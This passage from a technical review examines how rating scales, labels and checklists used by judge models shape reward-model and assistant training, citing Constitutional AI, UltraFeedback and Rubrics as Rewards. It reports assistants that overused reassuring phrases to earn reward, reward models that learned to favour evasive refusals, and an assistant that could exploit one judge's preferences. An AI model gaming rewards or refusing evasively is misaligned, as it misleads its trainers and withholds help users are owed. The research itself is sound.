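The test doesn't support that conclusion, because the shifts were random and mostly cancelled out. A one-step shift also can't reverse a preference, since "slightly better" can only become a tie or "better". The test didn't cover a judge that consistently leans one way. The results do give a rough idea of how much single runs vary, since adding more noise to the labels should not have raised accuracy by nearly four points. That variation is larger than the average lead of learned thresholds over scaling.

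Replacing labels with completely random ones did more harm. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2%, near chance, when all were. This noise resembles the errors of a judge that sometimes misreads a response altogether, though such a judge's mistakes would probably cluster on certain kinds of response.

When the size of the gap between two scores is unreliable, a developer can use only the order of the gaps, from smallest to largest. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, 2025) ranks comparisons from weak to strong using only the relative order of signals such as how quickly people chose or how many annotators agreed. A similar method for judges might treat a gap of three points as stronger than a gap of one, without assuming that it is three times as strong.

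Another approach is to have the reward model output a probability for each of several ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this, then uses the probabilities to calculate the chance that one response would get a higher rating than another. The model can learn from ordinary preferences. Adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for single responses gave the ratings a fixed meaning, but changed average ranking accuracy over four benchmarks by only −0.3 to +0.7 percentage points, depending on the size of the model.

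### Labels from prompted judges

Two studies from autumn 2026 use a prompted judge's scores on different scales in training, although neither trains a reward model. Gondara and colleagues used one judge's scores to pick the best response to each prompt, kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those responses, and trained a small model to imitate them. They trained 66 models, and four other judges compared the models' answers with strong reference answers.

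Training on selected responses generally beat training on random ones, but no scale clearly beat another. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did worse than those trained on 1-to-5 selections in all 12 combinations of judge and share of responses kept, but usually by too little to distinguish from chance. The experiment could not reliably detect differences in win rate smaller than about three to five points. The scales also selected very different responses, with an average overlap of only 2% between two scales at the strictest setting, yet the resulting models were similar. Many different selections may have been good enough for imitation, which uses only the chosen responses. A reward model also has to learn what makes the other responses worse, so tied scores could matter more when training one.

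Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used a judge's scores directly as rewards. The judge checked each response against a list of criteria and gave each criterion either a true/false label or a score from 0 to 10. Training then compared eight responses to the same prompt. Compared with true/false labels, the 0-to-10 scores reduced ties in all eight settings and raised test results in 10 of 16 comparisons.

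With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the finer scale did better in seven of eight comparisons, but with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B it did better in only three. Most of the gains were small. The largest with GPT-OSS-20B was from 0.557 to 0.589, on a test of research questions.

GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts were also less accurate on the finer scale in all four settings where Zhang and colleagues checked them against the majority verdict of three stronger models. The finer scale's additional distinctions between responses apparently made up for the extra errors. A developer who chose a scale by the accuracy of single verdicts would have picked the true-or-false scale, which produced the worse model after training in most comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge.

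## From written principles to rewards in three training methods

Three influential methods for training on a judge's verdicts use different formats. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model choose between two responses. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) had a model score responses on scales with a description for every level. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared weighted checklists with a single overall score. None of the three teams varied a rating scale while keeping everything else the same.

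### Constitutional AI and its labels

In Anthropic's method, a model first criticises and rewrites its own responses according to 16 short principles. After training on the rewritten responses, the model writes two new responses to each of 182,831 prompts, most of them meant to provoke harmful answers. A judge then sees both responses, labelled A and B, and one principle picked at random. Under one of the principles, the judge considers which response is less harmful and chooses what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

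A program reads the probabilities that the judge assigns to A and B and rescales them to add up to 1, so the judge itself gives no score. If the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.14, for example, A gets a label of 0.8. The reward model learns from these labels and from 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful responses are.

Bai and colleagues also tried hard labels, which record only the judge's choice as a 1 or a 0, and found that the soft labels led to "much better results". They suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options the judge gave a probability of 0.8 were right about 80% of the time.

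The probabilities became much less useful when the judge wrote out its reasoning first. The judge usually named the better response at the end of its reasoning, so it then gave that response a probability close to 1. The team addressed this by *clamping* the probabilities, which means moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 helped slightly, and a range of 0.4 to 0.6 helped more. Without clamping, the trained assistants gave more extreme responses.

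The narrower range discards nearly all information about confidence. If almost every label is close to 0 or 1, clamping turns nearly all of them into 0.4 or 0.6, which is a two-level scale again. These clamped labels differ from hard labels in how far apart training pushes the rewards. Training stops widening the gap between rewards at 4.6 for a label of 0.99 and at 0.4 for a label of 0.6.

Smaller differences in reward could help for reasons unrelated to calibration. Training of this kind usually subtracts a penalty from the reward as the assistant moves away from its starting point, and the penalty has more effect when the rewards are small. Clamping may also have changed the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, because the same reward model learned both, and the team describes clamping only the judge's labels. A developer who copies the 0.4 to 0.6 range but not the other settings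 may not get the same benefit.

The team varied the label format and retrained, but it describes the results without giving scores for each version. It changed how a program recorded the judge's choice but kept the judge's question the same. The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate because the judge that reasoned was a different model from the one that did not.

### Rewards that the assistant overuses

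Training for too long on these rewards made the assistants harsh or made them add the same comforting phrases to most answers. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one assistant correctly said no, but then told the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were. Such phrases presumably earned a high reward in some conversations, and the assistant learned to use them almost everywhere.

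Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions and accusations, which seemed to help. A finer scale would probably not have solved this problem, because a judge biased toward reassurance can give it high scores on any scale.

The instructions for human raters had a similar effect. In earlier work, the team had asked people to choose the more harmless response, and a refusal such as "I can't answer that" is completely harmless. Bai and colleagues think this produced many labels favouring evasive answers, and that reward models trained on those labels learned to reward evasion. For the new evaluation, they told raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The difference in measured harmlessness between two kinds of older assistant then became much smaller, probably because the one trained to be harmless was also the more evasive. This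 suggests that an omission in a standard can affect how the trained model behaves, although it wasn't a controlled experiment.

Anthropic still uses written principles in training. Its audit scores finished models on a scale of −3 to +3, so readers can't infer the format of the training labels from it.

### UltraFeedback's two kinds of score

UltraFeedback is a public dataset of 255,864 responses from 17 models to about 64,000 prompts, scored by GPT-4. For each prompt, GPT-4 scored four responses together, each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The honesty scores cover whether a response expresses uncertainty where it should, much like the principle in the melatonin example.

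GPT-4 also had a description of each level. The levels for following instructions run from "Irrelevant" at 1 through "Partial Compliance" at 3 to "Comprehensive Compliance" at 5. GPT-4 sometimes applied a stricter standard than the descriptions set. When one user asked for the general consensus on when to take vitamin D, a response that gave it in a few sentences got a 4 because it could have included more detail, although the user hadn't asked for detail and the description of a 5 didn't require it. Two longer responses got a 5.

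In a separate request, GPT-4 received one response at a time, wrote advice on how to improve it, and scored the response overall from 1 to 10. Only the ends of the scale had labels, "worst" and "best".

Cui and colleagues publish average scores for each model but not how often GPT-4 gave each score. Stanford AIMS Lab's page about the dataset, *UltraFeedback*, lists averages from 2.60 for the two weakest models to 4.50 for GPT-4. The mean of the 17 averages is about 3.7, so the scores tend to be high but are not all at the top of the scale.

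The number of training pairs gives a rough idea of how often responses tied. Four responses form six pairs, so 63,967 prompts could produce 383,802 pairs, and Cui and colleagues used 340,025. If they dropped only ties, about 11% of pairs tied. Gondara and colleagues found that 24% to 30% of pairs tied on a single 1-to-5 score. Averaging four such scores allows 17 values, from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which should reduce ties. The varied quality of the 17 models probably reduced them too.

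### Reward models and assistants trained on each score

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged aspect scores and another on the overall scores, using the gap between two responses' scores as the margin. Across four sets of human preferences, the model trained on aspect scores agreed with people 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on overall scores. About three-quarters of that difference came from WebGPT, a set of question-answering comparisons, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%.

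WebGPT may be the most informative of the four tests. More than half of the training pairs were the same for both models, and these came from other datasets that correspond to the other three tests. WebGPT had no corresponding training data, so the UltraFeedback scores probably mattered most there.

This is a direct comparison of trained reward models, but it can't show which part of the format made the difference. The formats differed in their range, descriptions, number of possible values and number of responses in the prompt, and in whether the judge rated four aspects or gave one overall judgement. Cui and colleagues favour the explanations that separate aspects are more precise and that seeing four responses together helps the judge keep a consistent standard.

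The overall scores also had a fault. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the dataset by score and found responses scored 10 out of 10 whose written critiques were highly negative. It narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. A program that recorded a 1 as a 10 would produce this pattern. If the reward model trained on overall scores learned from these errors, they could explain part of its lower accuracy.

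The damage depends on how a developer uses the scores. About 2,000 faulty responses would be less than 1% of the dataset, but a program that picks the highest-scoring response for each prompt will usually pick any response with a false 10. If each error affects a different prompt, about 3% of prompts would have a bad response as their preferred example. Argilla avoided the problem by using the aspect scores to train its model, Notus.

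*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two kinds of score by training an assistant with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The table gives average test results by category.

| Category | Before this training | Overall score | Averaged aspect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
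| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Following instructions | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |

Training on the aspect scores gave results that were 0.7 points higher on average, and higher in three of the six categories. Training on either score made far more difference than the choice between them. With the aspect scores, switching from DPO to training with a reward model raised the average by another 1.2 points, to 62.2.

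Ivison and colleagues also found that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better assistant. Adding more kinds of training data raised one reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 61.0% to 79.8%, but the average score of the assistant trained with it fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A one-point gain from a better rating scale could therefore easily fail to improve the assistant too.

### How scores become pairs

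A widely used version of UltraFeedback contains one pair of responses for each prompt. The preferred response is the one with the highest score, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). The assistant Zephyr was trained on these pairs.

This rule discards most of the information in the scores. Four responses with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 1 might produce a pair with a gap of four points or one, and the finished pair doesn't record which.

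Preferring the response with the higher average score also hides disagreements between principles, which *Helpful or Safe?* describes as a choice between values. Suppose one response gets a 2 for honesty because it is overconfident, and a 5 each for truthfulness, following instructions and helpfulness, for an average of 4.25. A second response gets a 5 for honesty, a 4 for truthfulness, a 4 for following instructions and a 3 for helpfulness, for an average of 4.0. The first response is preferred despite its low honesty score. A developer who cares most about honesty would have to give it more weight or require a minimum honesty score.

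In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of response pairs matters. They collected responses from 30 models to the UltraFeedback prompts and had a judge score them from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects. They then chose pairs in different ways and trained an assistant and a reward model on each set. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on tests scored from 0 to 1.

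| How they chose each pair | Assistant | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses at random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four and a random other | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best and worst of 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Largest plausible gap, as a model predicts it | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large Qwen model's response over a small one's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the assistant and 0.02 for the reward model as possible noise. With the best response paired with the worst, the assistant scored 0.075 higher than with the usual UltraFeedback rule, or 7.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. That is about ten times the advantage of aspect scores in Ivison and colleagues' experiment, though the two studies used different models and tests. Part of the gain may come from choosing among 30 responses instead of four.

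The last method in the table assumes that the larger model's response is better, so it uses no scores. Its pairs produced the best assistant but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models.

These results also suggest that the best scale depends on how a developer chooses pairs. A coarse scale can usually separate an excellent response from a terrible one, so a developer who pairs extremes may gain little from extra points on the scale. Pairing responses at random requires the judge to detect smaller differences.

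### A constant shift in the scores

Suppose a developer rewords a five-point scale and the judge becomes exactly one point more lenient. The table shows hypothetical scores for four answers to the melatonin question.

| Answer | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat yes, with no caveat | 1 | 2 |
| Vague advice that everyone is different | 2 | 3 |
| Flat yes, followed by a late caveat | 3 | 4 |
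| Explains the uncertainty, but leans slightly too far towards yes | 4 | 5 |

Methods that compare responses to the same prompt are unaffected. The last answer still scores highest, so it is the preferred response in the usual UltraFeedback pair. If the scores serve directly as rewards, the average rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and the standard deviation stays at 1.12. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 on both versions.

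A fixed cutoff gives a different result. If the developer trains the assistant to imitate every answer that scores at least 3, it learns from two answers under the old scale and three under the new one. The added answer is the vague advice, although the judge's ranking hasn't changed.

A constant shift can also change the ranking when scores reach the top of the scale. If the judge became two points more lenient, the scores would be 3, 4, 5 and 5, because it can't give a 6. The flat yes with a late caveat would tie with the better answer, and a program that breaks ties at random would pick the worse answer half the time.

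Real format changes are rarely this regular. For example, when Xu and colleagues reordered the levels, the top-ranked response changed for 15% to 41% of prompts.

### Checklists and single scores as rewards

Rubrics as Rewards uses a judge's verdicts directly, without pairs or a reward model. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a checklist of 7 to 20 items, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 responses to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and the training algorithm compared their rewards with one another.

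In the *explicit* version, the judge decides separately whether a response satisfies each item, and a program calculates:

reward = (sum of the weights of the satisfied items) / (sum of all the weights)

An essential item has a weight of 1.0, a pitfall 0.9, an important item 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose the melatonin question has one item of each kind: the response should mention that the evidence is thin (essential), invent no studies (pitfall), draw no firm conclusion (important) and suggest asking a doctor (optional). The flat yes with a late caveat satisfies the first two items, so its reward is 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66.

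In the *implicit* version, the judge reads the same checklist but returns one score from 1 to 10. The simplest alternative uses the same scale without a checklist. The implicit version beat this alternative by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA, which has multiple-choice science questions.

Another experiment, using training prompts from HealthBench itself, shows where the gain came from. Every version in the table uses a single score from 1 to 10 as the reward.

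| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | Result on 1,000 HealthBench conversations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |

The first version and the best one differed by 12 percentage points. They had the same number of scale points but different information about what a good answer contains, so the number of scale points can't explain the gap. A reference answer alone raised the result by 7.8 percentage points, so much of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge the right answer in some form.

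The comparison between the explicit and implicit versions is closer to a test of format, since both use the same checklists. But the versions also differ in how they combine the items. The explicit version judges each item separately and applies fixed weights, while the implicit version lets the judge weigh the items together and give a single score. Gunjal and colleagues report that the single score did best overall and that fixed weights can be brittle. The explicit version could give many more than ten distinct rewards, so finer distinctions did not guarantee a better assistant.

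In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the checklist helped most when the judge still gave a single score. This complicates Chen and colleagues' claim that checklists of independently verifiable items consistently outperform reward models that give a single score.

The tests also favoured checklists. HealthBench grades answers against lists that physicians wrote, and GPT-4o-mini both applied those lists and provided the rewards. An assistant could score well just by learning this judge's preferences. This objection applies less to the smaller gain on multiple-choice questions.

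The size of the benefit also depended on the judge. Gunjal and colleagues trained assistants on medical prompts with four different judges. Adding the checklist raised the result from 22.0% to 26.7% with the smallest judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a Qwen model twice that size.

### Labels and wording on the checklist

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues changed little more than the words in a rubric. When they removed the labels "essential", "important", "optional" and "pitfall" from the checklists and retrained the assistant, it scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Leaving out the pitfall items made no difference, and keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%.

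The gain from removing the labels may be noise. This experiment and the one above appear to share a setup, with full checklists written by the same model from reference answers, but it scored 37.2% here and 35.9% there. That 1.3-point difference is nearly as large as the 1.6 points gained by removing the labels. The result also doesn't show how anchors on a scale affect training, because the labels describe the importance of each item, not the meaning of each score.

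The wording of the pitfalls could have caused a more serious problem. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, such as "The response avoids misinformation", so that satisfying one earns a reward. But in their medical example, the pitfall begins "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. A judge that applies this wording literally would mark the item as satisfied when a response leaves out the risks, and the explicit version would then reward the omission. The item's title, "Avoid Overcorrection Risk", might lead the judge to the intended meaning. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting common mistakes, which would also explain why pitfalls didn't help.

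To catch such errors, a developer could write two responses for each item, one that clearly follows it and one that clearly violates it, and check which gets the higher reward.

### Retraining after changing only the scale

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Gondara and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the number of scale points. In both, the effect on the trained models was modest or uncertain.

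Neither experiment changed only the anchors, nor did any of the three methods above. Cui and colleagues' two reward models had different anchors, but their scores also differed in nearly every other way. To isolate the effect of the anchors, a developer could have the same judge score the same responses from 1 to 5 twice, once with words only at the ends of the scale and once with a full description of each score. The descriptions would have to avoid adding requirements, or the experiment would change the standard as well as the format.

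Such an experiment would need many training runs, because the effects are likely to be small. A common rule of thumb for the number of runs with each format is:

runs ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference to detect)²

If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, a developer needs about 16 runs with each format for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 64 for the same chance of detecting a half-point difference. Reward models are cheaper to train than assistants, so a developer could compare many formats on reward models first. Ivison and colleagues' results are a reason to train assistants with the most promising formats before choosing one.
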